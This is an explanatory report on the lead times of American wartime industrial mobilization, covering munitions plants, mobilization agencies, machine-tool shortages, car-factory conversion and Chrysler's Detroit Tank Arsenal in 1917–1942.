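# Lead Times of Wartime Industrial and Scientific Mobilization

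## What counts as a mobilization lead time

In industrial mobilization, a state shifts money, factories, materials and workers from their ordinary uses to a war or another urgent purpose. According to Schubert's short history of the subject for the US Army Center of Military History, the word "mobilization" dates from the 1850s, when it meant the Prussian army's preparations for deployment. It later covered whole economies, and in the Second World War it included scientists as well as factories.

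A lead time is the interval between a stated starting event and a stated result, such as the signing of a contract and the first delivery. People quote lead times for shells, ships, atomic bombs and vaccines, and the same measure would apply to a state that tried to redirect AI computing power quickly. Most of these figures are hard to compare because authors choose different starting events and results. The best-known case, American munitions production in the Second World War, took either eighteen months or more than five years, depending on which events are used.

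### Five stages and the critical path

Most programs pass through five stages. First, a government grants authority and money. Second, officials place firm orders, which are contracts that bind a supplier to deliver. Third, the supplier or the state obtains plants and tools, especially machine tools, which cut or shape metal parts and are therefore needed before other machines can be built. Fourth, the program delivers its first usable item, called first output. Fifth, production ramps up from first output to scale, which is the output the program needed, judged against its own target or its later peak.

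Hacker's *Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), a study for a Washington defense institute, divides American mobilization in much the same way but adds a step before funding, in which planners work out what the armed forces need and in what quantities. Hacker thinks this step could save the most time in the near term because planners can do it before any crisis. Where the product does not yet exist, researchers must also develop a working design.

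The stages overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the lead time. The lead time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The example below is an invented program to make shells in a new plant, with lengths in months chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Task | Length | Must follow | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and money | 3 | nothing | 0 | 3 |
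| Contracts | 2 | money | 3 | 5 |
| Putting up the building | 9 | contracts | 5 | 14 |
| Machine tools, order to delivery | 12 | contracts | 5 | 17 |
| Training workers | 4 | contracts | 5 | 9 |
| Installation and first shells | 2 | building, tools and training | 17 | 19 |
| Ramp-up to the target rate | 9 | first shells | 19 | 28 |

The steps add up to 41 months, but the program takes 28 because building and training go on while the tools are on order. Installation can't start until the three steps it depends on are all finished, in month 17. Halving the building time would therefore not shorten the program.

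Now suppose that officials order the tools at month 0, using money already in hand. The tools arrive in month 12, the building is ready in month 14, and the plant reaches its target rate in month 25. Ordering the tools five months earlier saves only three months, because the bottleneck is now the building rather than the tools.

Congress gave the US Army more than $8 billion in 1940 and $26 billion in 1941. Schubert writes that the money came faster than the Army could absorb it. More money alone could no longer shorten the lead time by much.

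### Surge and mobilization

A surge raises output from existing plants through longer hours and extra shifts. Mobilization in the stricter sense adds capacity, either by building new plants or by converting civilian plants to war production. A surge skips most of the plants-and-tools stage, which makes it quicker to start but tightly limits how much output can rise. Army officials told Congress in 1940 that they would need at least five months to raise output even if they already had enough plant. According to Hacker, new construction or conversion often took more than a year.

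*Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton et al., 2020) gives a rough idea of the upper limit on lead times. It calculates that American industry would need an average of 13.8 years to replace the country's stock of major weapon systems at normal production rates. At surge rates the average falls to 8.4 years, which is still far too long for most wars.

Equipping a new army strains industry much more than supplying an existing one. Ayres (1919), in *The War with Germany*, the War Department's statistical summary of the First World War, explained why using field guns. The first American plans of 1917 implied a need for about 3,200 light guns, including reserves. Keeping such an army supplied would take about 100 new guns a month, but getting it into the field within a reasonable time would take 300 or 400. Producing 3,200 guns takes 32 months at 100 a month and eight months at 400. Equipping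 the army quickly therefore requires three or four times the capacity needed to keep it supplied afterward.

In 1940 the United States chose to build new defense factories, and the government put more than $14 billion into them between 1940 and 1942. Roosevelt's opponents complained that it had not yet got the most out of the existing ones. German and Japanese planners tended to favor more output early, even though it meant less later. Hacker treats the American decision as one of strategy as much as industrial policy, because it meant that US forces would not have the weapons to fight at full capacity until late 1943.

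Terms for mobilization vary between sources. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison 2026) distinguishes operational mobilization, which activates and supplies existing forces, from strategic mobilization, which rapidly expands spending, personnel and weapons production. A factory surge counts as strategic mobilization under this definition, so Harrison's distinction differs from the one between existing and new plant.

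### Where the clock starts and stops

The common starting events for a lead time are a warning that the need is coming, a political decision to meet it, the grant of funds, and the contract. The usual finishing events are first output, a target rate of production, peak production, and an effect in the field. The right pair depends on who is asking. A contractor can reasonably count from the contract, but a government that wants to know how early it must act should count from the warning until the equipment has an effect in the field.

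French aircraft orders show that the first deliveries on a contract can arrive in time for a war when most of the order does not. In 1938 France began placing large orders with American firms, which eventually totaled $300 million in planes and engines. The industry needed roughly two years to move from a design to quantity production, and Cancian and colleagues report that only a third of the order had been delivered when Germany attacked in the spring of 1940.

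American ammunition production is a fuller example. The Munitions Program, a rearmament plan, dates from June 1940. The Army signed its first contract for a new powder plant that July and had 22 ammunition plants under construction by the end of the year. At the end of 1941, it had at least one plant of every essential type running, from TNT to shell loading. Most war goods reached full production in mid-1943, and deliveries of most types of munitions peaked in late 1943 or 1944. These dates come from Hacker, and the intervals below are calculated from them.

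| Clock starts | One ammunition plant of each type (end of 1941) | Full production of most items (mid-1943) | Peak deliveries (late 1943 into 1944) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich agreement, September 1938 | 3¼ years | 4¾ years | over 5 years |
| Munitions Program, June 1940 | 18 months | 3 years | over 3 years |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | under a month | 18 months | about 2 years or more |

The 1938 Munich Agreement, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, is a defensible starting point because the mood in Washington shifted after it and Roosevelt called for a larger air force that November. Counting from Munich, reaching full production took nearly five years.

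Through most of the 1930s, American planners assumed that mobilization would take eighteen months. Hacker counts from 1939 to mid-1943 and finds this far too optimistic. Counting from Pearl Harbor to mid-1943 instead gives the eighteen months they assumed, but that figure is useful only to a country that has already spent two or three years preparing.

Even when total production peaks, a critical item can still be in short supply. The Army later estimated that the country had made 21 million tons of ammunition during the war, shipped about half of it overseas, and expended less than a quarter of that half in combat. Yet troops in Europe were rationing heavy artillery shells in late 1944.

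### Early work, moving targets and famous successes

A lead time counted from an official date leaves out earlier work. When the United States entered the war, builders had already finished 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction. The head start was even longer for warships. Cancian and colleagues point out that Congress had authorized, before Pearl Harbor, every American battleship and fleet carrier that fought in the war. Small preparations count too. The rifle maker Winchester estimated that a trial order placed before the war had saved it a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle.

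Army planners between the wars had encouraged the habit of counting from one date with their idea of M-Day, a fixed day on which the country would switch to a war footing. No such day ever came, and Schubert argues that the idea kept planners from imagining measures that would begin before the fighting. For anyone starting without prior preparation, a lead time counted from a declaration of war is best read as a lower bound.

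Targets can also change during a mobilization, either up or down. In 1942 the Army lowered its planned strength for the next two years by 300,000 after a dispute over what industry could produce, and a program that lowers its target will reach it sooner. The target for heavy artillery ammunition, by contrast, rose. Officials curtailed production because the early campaigns used little of it, but demand then increased and manufacturers had to re-establish capacity they had given up. The program had met its early target by 1943 but never met its last one, and builders were still adding artillery ammunition plants when Germany surrendered.

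Peak dates can also mislead, since a peak may mark when orders fell rather than when factories reached full capacity. Some ammunition plants cut back within months of opening because stocks were piling up.

The American mobilization of 1940–1944 is the standard example, but it had unusual advantages. The historian Alan Gropman, quoted by Hacker, observed that growth began in a still-depressed economy with a great deal of idle capacity, and that the rise in industrial output was comparable to the peacetime rise of 1921–1925. One reason Hacker gives for studying the Second World War is that the First ended before American mobilization was complete. That is sensible if the aim is to learn how a mobilization works from beginning to end, but cases chosen because they were completed can't be used to estimate how often mobilizations finish too late.

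### The United States in 1917–1918

The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, without stockpiles of equipment or plans for producing it. The armistice came nineteen months later. Cancian and colleagues estimate that industry typically needed 12 to 18 months to go from the first order for artillery to quantity production. A gun program ordered in the first weeks of the war would therefore have reached quantity production between the spring and autumn of 1918, and the guns would still have had to be shipped across the Atlantic.

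The results roughly matched that arithmetic. American forces in France received 3,499 pieces of field artillery, of which 477 were American-made, and they used 130 of those 477 in battle. Their guns fired some 8.1 million rounds in all, but only 8,400 American-made rounds were fired in battle, about one-thousandth of the total. These figures, from Ayres, show how much the choice of finishing event matters even here, since American industry supplied 14 percent of the guns received in France but only about 6 percent of those on the firing line. Harrison puts the American-made share at 10 percent for artillery and tanks and 20 percent for aircraft.

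Much of the rest arrived after the fighting ended. American plants had completed 1,642 artillery units by the armistice and more than 3,000 by the end of April 1919. They had completed 64 light tanks by the armistice and 778 by the end of March. Ayres cautions that the later artillery totals exaggerate the work done after November, because hundreds of guns were complete at the armistice except for a single component, which was on the critical path and delayed the whole gun.

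First output can be a misleading measure of lead time, as shipbuilding shows. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, which the government created ten days after declaring war, took delivery of its first newly contracted steel ship in January 1918, about nine months later. By the armistice the corporation had 470 ships, and its best month so far had been October 1918. It finished in 1922 with 2,312 ships, about four-fifths of which came after the armistice.

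The officials in charge did not accept that they had failed. In *America's Munitions 1917-1918*, Crowell (1919), the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for munitions, argued that the United States had knowingly given up output in 1918 to build capacity for 1919 and 1920. Britain and France had offered in late 1917 to equip every American division arriving in 1918. They wanted America to send explosives, shells and, above all, men. In July 1918 alone, 306,000 American soldiers crossed the Atlantic, more than three times the number scheduled, and they often left their guns behind to save space.

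A good part of Crowell's defense of his own record holds up. The Army had decided as early as June 1917 to rely on French and British guns for its first divisions, and American explosives reached the Allies in huge quantities. American plants, which were already making smokeless powder for the Allies before 1917, matched the combined output of Britain and France over the nineteen months. High explosives needed new plants, but by the autumn of 1918 American output was over 40 percent above Britain's. The defense is weaker for guns, where Ayres concedes that the factories were slower than "had been hoped and planned," and weaker still for aircraft. A joint Army and Navy board asked in July 1917 for 22,000 planes within twelve months, but sixteen months later industry had built 11,754, with spare parts for about a third of them.

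So American weapons were scarce at the front partly because industry was slow and partly because the allies had divided the work, which a country fighting alone could not have done. Nineteen months was also a short time. Nineteen months after June 1940 was January 1942, when the new ammunition plants were opening. According to production tables in Cancian and colleagues, the United States made about 1 percent of its wartime artillery ammunition in 1941 and about 42 percent in 1943. If the fighting had stopped in January 1942, even this widely admired mobilization would have produced very few shells, although many new factories had been built.

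## From warning to firm orders in the United States, 1938–1941

Before a new war factory could start, the government needed legal authority, money from Congress, a statement of what the armed forces wanted and how much, and a contract with a firm. In 1938 it had little of this. The Army's Ordnance Department, which bought weapons and ammunition, spent $25 million that fiscal year, and its own arsenals could supply at most 5 percent of what the Army would need in a war. Hacker cites polls from 1937 in which 82 percent of Americans favored banning private companies from selling munitions.

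Funding came before authority, quantities and contracts were settled. Ordnance spending reached about $150 million in fiscal year 1940, and the Munitions Program of June 1940 added $6 billion, enough to equip 1.2 million men and build factories for an army of four million.

Historians disagree about how much of this delay the country could have avoided. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, argues that the United States could have produced more munitions sooner and perhaps shortened the war, and he puts much of the blame on politics and poor organization. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who helped direct the effort, repeatedly said that industry would need 18 months to mobilize. If he was right, better politics could have started mobilization earlier but could not have made it faster.

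### The Industrial Mobilization Plans

The National Defense Act of 1920 made the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for planning industrial mobilization. Military planners issued Industrial Mobilization Plans in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. *Apt Pupil* (Irish, 2006) credits Dwight Eisenhower, then a staff officer, with writing the first detailed one. The plans were short. Gropman gives the length of the 1933 plan as 102 pages with an appendix of draft bills, and the 1939 plan had only 18 pages.

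All of the plans depended on M-Day. The planners assumed that on that day the president would put the whole war economy under a single agency with sweeping powers, and that military officers would run much of it until civilians could take over. They expected M-Day to coincide with a declaration of war and found it "inconceivable" that the country would start mobilizing earlier. A fixed date was useful because a production schedule needs a starting point and the Army wanted to draft men and buy their equipment at about the same time. But the War Department dropped the idea in 1939, when it was clear that industry would expand without a formal declaration.

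In August 1939 Roosevelt asked a new War Resources Board, led by Edward Stettinius of United States Steel, to review the latest plan. The board endorsed most of it, but Roosevelt dissolved the board in November and kept its report secret. Gropman gives several reasons. The plan required laws on prices, wages, profits and labor that Roosevelt did not think Congress would pass. Critics already called the plan a scheme to drag the country into war and give soldiers control of the economy. The board had no members from labor or agriculture, two groups whose support Roosevelt needed for reelection. He was also unwilling to give up so much of his power, especially to men whose loyalty he had not tested.

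### Five agencies in under three years

Instead of a single administrator, Roosevelt created a series of agencies.

| Agency | Period | What it could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | August–November 1939 | Review the mobilization plan | Any executive power |
| National Defense Advisory Commission | May 1940–October 1941 | Advise the president and persuade firms | A chairman, and authority to give orders |
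| Office of Production Management | January 1941–January 1942 | Coordinate production, restrict some scarce materials and rate essential civilian orders | Firm control over civilian production, and the power to settle disputes with other agencies |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | September 1941–January 1942 | Set policy for dividing materials among military, civilian and foreign users | Sole authority, since other agencies held similar powers |
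| War Production Board | From January 1942 | Oversee industry and materials | Control of military contracts, and the president's backing in disputes |

Roosevelt could revive the Advisory Commission without asking Congress because a 1916 law still authorized it. Its seven members reported to him separately. In May 1940 he called for 50,000 airplanes a year, but nobody told the commission which types he meant or how many of each.

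The Office of Production Management had two heads, Knudsen and the labor leader Sidney Hillman, and businessmen seeking a decision could spend days or weeks going from one division to another. When its officials clashed with another agency over cutting car production in 1941, Roosevelt had to settle the dispute himself. The Supply Priorities and Allocations Board further complicated the lines of authority, because its executive head, Donald Nelson, worked under Knudsen in the Office of Production Management but outranked him on priorities.

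Nelson then ran the War Production Board, which came closest of the five to what the planners had wanted, although the Army and Navy still placed their own contracts. The first agency whose director Roosevelt consistently supported was the Office of War Mobilization, which he created in May 1943 under James Byrnes. Gropman regards its creation as a return to the essentials of the rejected plan after almost four years of wasted effort.

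### Changing requirements

Contracts had to state quantities, and the Army kept changing them. Major General Charles Harris, the acting chief of ordnance, complained that the program had changed "at least seven times in the last fifteen months for most items." He found the orders for allied countries even less predictable. The head of the Ammunition Division pointed out that car companies began ordering equipment and materials 18 to 24 months before announcing a new model. His own staff were estimating ammunition needs largely from guesswork and First World War figures.

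The uncertainty discouraged firms from expanding. In May 1941 John Biggers of the Office of Production Management told Army leaders that industry did not want to build more capacity for Army orders without some assurance that the orders would justify it. In *The Victory Program*, a chapter of the Army's official history, Watson (1950) faults the high command for failing to appreciate how far ahead it had to place firm orders. But General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, reasonably worried that ordering too much too early might leave the Army with obsolescent equipment that had taken up capacity needed for something more urgent.

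The Victory Program was the first attempt to estimate how much production it would take to win the war. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, asked for an estimate on April 18, 1941. Roosevelt ordered the study on July 9, in language that partly echoed Patterson's memorandum, and the Army and Navy delivered their estimates on September 25. The process took a little over five months, including almost twelve weeks before the president's order.

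Major Albert Wedemeyer had about ninety days to prepare most of the Army's part. Kirkpatrick's *Strategic Estimates* (1992) describes how Wedemeyer started with the country's aims, then worked out the strategy to achieve them, the forces the strategy required, and how the Army should organize, equip and train those forces. Nobody in Washington could tell him authoritatively what the aims were, so he wrote his own statement of them, which the Secretary of War approved. They included fighting as Britain's ally to end totalitarian rule in Europe and denying Japan undisputed control of the western Pacific.

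Wedemeyer also needed an upper limit on the Army's size. He took the number of able-bodied men in the country, subtracted those whom industry, the Navy and other agencies would need, and arrived at about 8.8 million. The General Staff divided this force into units, and supply officers then spent two weeks calculating the equipment those units would need. The planners took July 1, 1943, as the earliest date the Army could be ready for major operations, and allowed a year and a half to two years between planning and execution.

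The manpower estimate was very close to the 8.3 million or so that the Army reached. This is only limited evidence of foresight, because Wedemeyer had assumed that the Army would take nearly every man available, and it more or less did. The planners were far off on the composition of the force. They expected 215 divisions, 61 of them armored, but the Army ended up with 91, 16 of them armored. Watson thinks the high estimate was still useful for setting production targets because much of the equipment went to allied armies. One member of the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board said that industry couldn't produce some of the items before 2050. In 1942, officials fought over whether the economy could meet the military's targets at all.

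The Victory Program did not delay the first factories. When it was finished in September 1941, the Munitions Program was already fifteen months old and some of its plants were close to opening. The Army had needed only a rough figure to order them, enough capacity for four million men. More exact requirements mattered for the much larger expansion after Pearl Harbor, but the Army replaced the Victory Program with a new one in January 1942.

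### Foreign orders, surveys and trial contracts

Aircraft makers got an early start because foreign governments were ready to buy before Washington was. In 1938 British and French aircraft orders were five times as large as American ones, and the two governments also paid for new American factories to make products such as aircraft engines. Because these buyers had money and knew what they wanted, the firms did not have to wait for Congress or the War Department.

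Once American orders grew, they competed with foreign orders for the same materials and factories. After March 1941, when the Lend-Lease Act let Roosevelt supply allies without immediate payment, so many new planes went to Britain that the Army's air arm fell behind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (2013).

The interwar planners had also sent officers to find out which factories could make what. By 1940 they had surveyed some 30,000 firms, and more than 90 percent of wartime ordnance contracts went to firms on their lists. But with so many firms surveyed, the Army would probably have hired many of them anyway. It also did not use its formal scheme for allocating particular factories to particular supply services. More direct evidence comes from the Army's later estimate that production studies, which examined how a plant would make a given item and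 where bottlenecks might arise, saved at least three months.

Educational orders were small trial contracts that paid a firm to acquire the tools and learn to make a military product before the Army needed it in quantity. Congress refused to fund such preparations at least four times in the 1920s and 1930s, then approved limited educational orders in 1938. Almost 300 companies benefited. Procurement officials estimated that about 85 percent of the money bought usable goods and equipment and the other 15 percent went to training.

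Winchester's estimate that its trial order saved a year on the M1 rifle is the best-known evidence for the policy. American Rifleman's *The Winchester Garand* (2005) gives dates that allow a rough check:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Educational order for 500 rifles | April 4, 1939 |
| Production contract for 65,000 rifles | September 20, 1939 |
| First 100 trial rifles delivered | December 27, 1940 |
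| First rifles shipped under the production contract | April 1941 |

The Army placed the large contract before Winchester had delivered a single trial rifle, so the trial gave the firm a head start of only five and a half months. Had Winchester begun in September 1939 and taken as long to make its first rifles, they would have arrived in June 1941 instead of December 1940. The dates therefore account for a little under half of the claimed year. The rest could be real, since Winchester was talking about expanding production rather than making its first rifles, and mistakes on a run of 500 are cheaper than mistakes on 65,000. The Army might also have placed the large order later without the trial order. But the year is the company's own estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so it is safer to read it as "several months to a year."

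### Contracts that let work begin early

Many firms did not want defense work. In the mid-1930s, congressional investigators had accused arms makers of profiteering, and companies feared being left with useless factories when the emergency ended. Peacetime purchasing by competitive bidding was also slow and required firms to price products they had never made.

According to Hacker's *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet* (2025), officials abandoned competitive bidding during the emergency and negotiated directly with firms they thought capable. This made the plant surveys more valuable, because under competitive bidding a promising firm might lose to a cheaper one. When choosing companies to run its new ammunition plants, the Army put management ability and financial stability ahead of experience with explosives.

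The cost-plus-fixed-fee contract let a contractor start work before anyone knew what the job would cost. The government reimbursed the contractor's costs and added a fee agreed in advance. Congress had banned an earlier version, with a fee set as a percentage of costs, after the abuses of the First World War described in *Acquisition in World War II*. Suppose a job expected to cost $10 million ends up costing $12 million. A 5 percent fee would rise from $500,000 to $600,000, rewarding the contractor for the overrun, whereas a fixed fee would stay at $500,000. Even with a fixed fee, the contractor had little reason to economize.

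Congress also changed the tax rules in 1940 to let firms deduct the cost of a new defense plant over five years instead of sixteen. On a $16 million plant, this would raise the annual deduction from $1 million to $3.2 million. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, was furious at these concessions and thought the government should build its own plants and conscript managers to run them. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought business would not cooperate unless it could make money.

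Each change to the M1 required negotiating new terms with Winchester, so the company generally adopted improvements some months later than the government's own armory at Springfield.

### Political delay and the 18-month estimate

Gropman's case is strongest for the twenty months between the Munich Agreement and the Munitions Program, when appropriations were small and the long wait for new plants had hardly begun. Yet Roosevelt was only partly responsible. Gropman also describes a Congress afraid of being drawn into war and industrialists who resisted government control, and he cites the historian Robert Cuff, who thought the president had very little freedom to act. Hacker goes further and argues that Roosevelt's gradual approach helped, because it started industrial mobilization more than 18 months before Pearl Harbor.

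The case is weaker after June 1940. The Army signed its first powder-plant contract within weeks, without a powerful central agency. Builders completed the main phase of plant construction in the summer of 1942, well before Byrnes took charge, so most of the new plants went up under the arrangements that Gropman criticizes. Output did not peak until late 1943 and early 1944, and a stronger agency might have brought that peak forward. About five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, which suggests the economy could have produced more. But those workers would have needed machinery, and Gropman reports that officials who surveyed industry found machine tools to be the most serious shortage.

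Winchester is a useful test of Knudsen's estimate because it was an experienced rifle maker with a firm order for a weapon the Army had already adopted. It still took about nineteen months to ship its first rifles under the production contract, partly because of a design change. The first full set of ammunition plants had taken about as long. According to an Army history quoted by Hacker, capacity generally grew one to two years after Congress had paid for it.

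Eighteen months therefore looks like a fair estimate of the time from a funded order to first output where a firm needed new plant or tools. Full production took longer. These cases do not prove that eighteen months was the minimum, because they all began in peacetime, when officials had limited power to put military orders ahead of civilian work.

Assessments of the planners depend on which part of their work is considered. Gropman says they failed to improve on the First World War, while the Naval History and Heritage Command traces the American economic victory to planning that began in 1920. Roosevelt discarded their scheme for running the economy, but procurement officers used their surveys and lists of scarce items, and early funding for machine tools followed their priorities. Machine tools took so long to arrive that ordering more of them in 1939 would probably have saved more time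 than creating the War Production Board a year earlier.

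## Building war plants and converting car factories

The United States expanded its war production by building new factories, mostly at government expense, and by converting civilian ones. Conversion could save time because the buildings, workers and managers were already in place, but it suited some goods much better than others. The car companies, the usual example of conversion, did much of their early war work in new plants.

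### Which goods could use existing factories

Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026), a study of the car industry's conversion written for a Washington defense institute, and Hacker's work together show roughly which products were made in converted car factories and which in new plants.

| Goods | Main source of capacity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks and jeeps | Converted car plants | Close to what the plants already made |
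| Bomb casings, shell bodies and other metal parts | Converted plants of many kinds | Ordinary metalworking |
| Tanks and aircraft | New assembly plants, with many parts from converted ones | Car plants lacked suitable space, layouts and tools |
| Powder, explosives and shell loading | New plants | Too few civilian plants were suitable |

The Army had too many truck models from different firms because competitive bidding required it to keep its specifications loose and buy from the lowest bidder. Once officials could negotiate with chosen manufacturers in 1940, they cut the number of suppliers and models.

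A factory's wartime work depended more on its production methods than on its usual product. International Silver, a Connecticut tableware company, made bazooka parts and bomb casings, and car manufacturers produced almost 90 percent of the bombs that American aircraft dropped. Converted factories could shape the metal, but the plants that made and loaded the explosives were mostly new. Finished bombs and shells therefore depended on both kinds of plant, and extra casings were of no use until a loading plant was ready to fill them.

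### Government-built plants

The Army's Ordnance Department had learned in the First World War that it would need to build much of its own ammunition industry. Existing plants could not meet the demand even at full capacity. Private investors had little reason to build more, since demand for ammunition collapses when a war ends.

The Army therefore used government-owned, contractor-operated plants. The government paid for and owned the factory and its equipment, and a private company ran it for a fee. The first contract went to the chemical company DuPont for a $26 million smokeless-powder plant. Quaker Oats, Procter & Gamble and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams later ran plants that loaded bombs and shells. By Hacker's count, the Army put about $3 billion into more than 60 ammunition plants through 1942, and the Navy built another ten for over $150 million.

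American builders took an average of only nine months to put up a shell-loading plant, whereas no British ordnance plant had gone up in less than a year. Hacker says the new plants began production so soon because America had a large supply of experienced managers and workers. The nine months covers only construction, and the first full set of ammunition plants took about seventeen months from the first contract. Builders had finished 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction by Pearl Harbor, but the country had still made very little artillery ammunition.

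Outside the ammunition industry, much of the money came through the Defense Plant Corporation, which the government created on August 22, 1940, under its main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The corporation paid for factories and their machinery and leased them to companies, which did not have to raise the money themselves. The government bore the loss if nobody wanted a factory after the war. Carmakers were the largest beneficiaries of the corporation's spending on plants for the War Department, with $767 million of the $1.53 billion going to plants connected with them.

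Aircraft companies had begun expanding with foreign orders and tax concessions. But the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* says that the government eventually paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting plants for aircraft production. The necessary capacity was almost complete within a year after the United States entered the war.

Public ownership probably saved the most time at the beginning of a project. Before building with its own money, a company had to estimate how long the emergency would last and what the factory would be worth afterward. If it was only going to operate the factory, it could leave those questions to the government and start on the design.

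### The machine tool shortage

The new buildings also needed machine tools, which took six to twelve months to arrive. In 1940 about 200 firms, averaging fewer than 100 employees, made most of the country's industrial machine tools. Almost every defense industry ordered from them at about the same time. Many hesitated to expand because they feared that excess capacity would bankrupt them if the orders stopped.

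Chrysler needed about 1,000 machine tools for its tank plant and more than 7,000 for aircraft engines. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones for the aircraft engines it was making.

Purchasing procedures added to the delay. Contractors usually ordered tools only after settling the main contract for the finished product, and many waited until they needed the tools immediately. A completed building could therefore stand idle for months.

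To fix this problem, the government ordered tools before it knew which contractors would use them. The Defense Plant Corporation paid for a pool of tools that officials could assign to contractors as needs arose. This moved the risk of cancelled orders from the toolmakers to the government. The corporation made its first large tool purchase, worth $235 million, in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942.

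The May 1941 order came late, eleven months after the Munitions Program began and nine months after the corporation was created. At the usual delivery times of the period, tools ordered that month would have arrived between November 1941 and May 1942. An earlier order would have helped, although some of the gain would have depended on how quickly the toolmakers could expand.

Wanek's own evidence suggests that the pool was a more modest success than he claims when he writes that it made tools "immediately available" once officials had identified a need. Late in 1943, Chrysler's aircraft-engine plant in Chicago still had only about three-quarters of the tools it needed. K. T. Keller, the company's president, recalled that the tank plant "never once had all of the machine tools and equipment" on its schedules. Tank plants had particular trouble because the Navy and the Army's air arm had priority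 over the Ordnance Department for tools. A pool was also better suited to standard tools than to specialized ones, which engineers could not specify until they knew the design of the part.

Poor distribution caused some of the shortage. Companies hoarded tools they were not using, or kept them on less urgent work while other defense plants went without. The Ordnance Department set up panels in each of its districts to find underused tools.

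### Cutting car production

The American car industry sold about 3.7 million cars in 1940 and employed more than half a million people. Its engineers knew how to organize mass production, and Knudsen wanted them to solve the problems of making new weapons and then pass the finished designs to smaller companies. But carmakers had little reason to hurry, because sales were recovering from the Depression and the tools and training for defense work would have limited use after the war. In 1940 only about 8 percent of the industry's workers were in defense production.

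On April 17, 1941, Knudsen, acting for the Office of Production Management, met the manufacturers and proposed a 20 percent cut in car production for six months, starting August 1. After negotiation, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler accepted a 21.5 percent cut, and medium-sized firms accepted a 15 percent cut. The smallest companies were exempt.

The 20 percent cut was mild because the baseline was the record output of the previous twelve months. Annual sales had risen from about two million cars in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941. Cutting the 1941 figure by 20 percent would leave about three million, 50 percent more than in 1938.

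Officials were cautious because they feared mass layoffs if car production fell before defense contracts were ready, and they still did not know how much the military would need. Stopping car production also would not by itself equip the assembly lines to make weapons. But the car industry had used 18 percent of the country's steel in 1939, and every additional car took materials and labor that defense contractors wanted. Announcing the cut in advance increased this competition in the short run, because carmakers tried to raise output before it took effect and steel companies rushed to supply them.

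The Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, a rival agency, considered the voluntary cut inadequate and announced a compulsory 50 percent reduction without consulting Knudsen's staff. Roosevelt had to settle the resulting dispute, after which Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43 percent for the year from August 1941 to July 1942.

The prospect of losing car business seems to have made war contracts more attractive. In autumn 1941, TIME's *tanks please* reported that Ford and General Motors were preparing to make tanks, which was welcome news for suppliers and workers facing a decline in car production.

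The bargaining ended after the attack on Pearl Harbor. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board ordered automakers to stop making passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas. The industry's defense work grew by 46 percent over the next two months. By July, an estimated 95.1 percent of the industry was doing defense work.

The government ended car production a little over nine months after the April 1941 meeting, and war work reached 95.1 percent of the industry's activity about fifteen months after the meeting. Counting only from the end of car production makes the conversion appear to have taken five months. The war-work share would have risen sharply when car production stopped even if the companies had made no additional weapons. The 46 percent increase is better evidence of growth in war work, although some of that growth probably came from new plants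 that were opening anyway.

It is unclear whether the industry could have converted more of its factories sooner. Early estimates of the convertible share ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the companies' own estimates were at the low end. Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, later told a Senate committee led by Harry Truman that carmakers had supplied inaccurate data. The committee observed that the companies changed their position only after government restrictions had made car production impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence of deliberate deception, but the companies had an interest in low estimates because a plant that officials considered unsuitable for weapons could keep making cars.

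The carmakers also had technical arguments against converting their factories. Assembling large military equipment often required reinforced buildings, which few of them had, and a tank plant needed a different layout and many more machine tools than a car plant.

As of October 1941, the companies planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new government-funded facilities and 38 percent in converted ones. These figures reflect how the companies had scheduled the work and don't measure how much plant was physically convertible. Car production also still occupied much of the existing space at the time. An earlier cut in car production would probably have freed more factories for parts and simpler goods, but the tool shortage would have limited how quickly anyone could use them.

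### The Detroit Tank Arsenal

The Army built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, using hand tools and a different design for each. In 1940 it had 28 tanks ready for combat. To build more tanks, it first turned to locomotive manufacturers, which were used to heavy machinery but built only a few specialized machines at a time.

In June 1940 Knudsen asked Keller whether Chrysler could make tanks. *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot 2001) repeats a legend that Keller said yes and then asked where he could see one. Chrysler had idle factory space but wanted to keep it for cars, and Knudsen favored putting mass production under one roof. The government agreed to build and equip a plant outside Detroit for $21 million. Chrysler would operate it and sell each tank for $33,500.

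The dates below come from Bos and Talbot, History of War's *Medium Tank M2*, and monthly production figures in Jackson's *The American Automobile Industry in World War Two*.

| Date | Event | Months from contract |
|---|---|---|
| June 17, 1940 | Chrysler receives blueprints for the M2A1 tank | 2 before |
| August 15, 1940 | Army and Chrysler sign the contract | 0 |
| August 28, 1940 | Army cancels the M2A1 order | Under 1 |
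| September 11, 1940 | Ground preparation begins | 1 |
| Late January 1941 | Workers start moving in heavy machinery | 5 |
| April 11, 1941 | A pilot M3 tank makes its first short drive | 8 |
| July 1941 | First seven production tanks | 11 |
| October 1941 | Monthly output passes 100 | 14 |
| January 1942 | Total output passes 1,000 | 17 |
| July 1942 | The M4 Sherman replaces the M3 | 23 |
| December 1942 | Record month, with 907 tanks | 28 |

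The original contract called for Chrysler to begin production within twelve months, reach an output of 100 tanks a month within fifteen, and deliver 1,000 tanks by August 1942. Chrysler beat the first two deadlines slightly and the third by about seven months, even though the Army abandoned the M2A1 thirteen days after ordering it. German tanks in France had carried more powerful guns, and the Army wanted a larger tank with a 75-millimeter gun, which became the M3.

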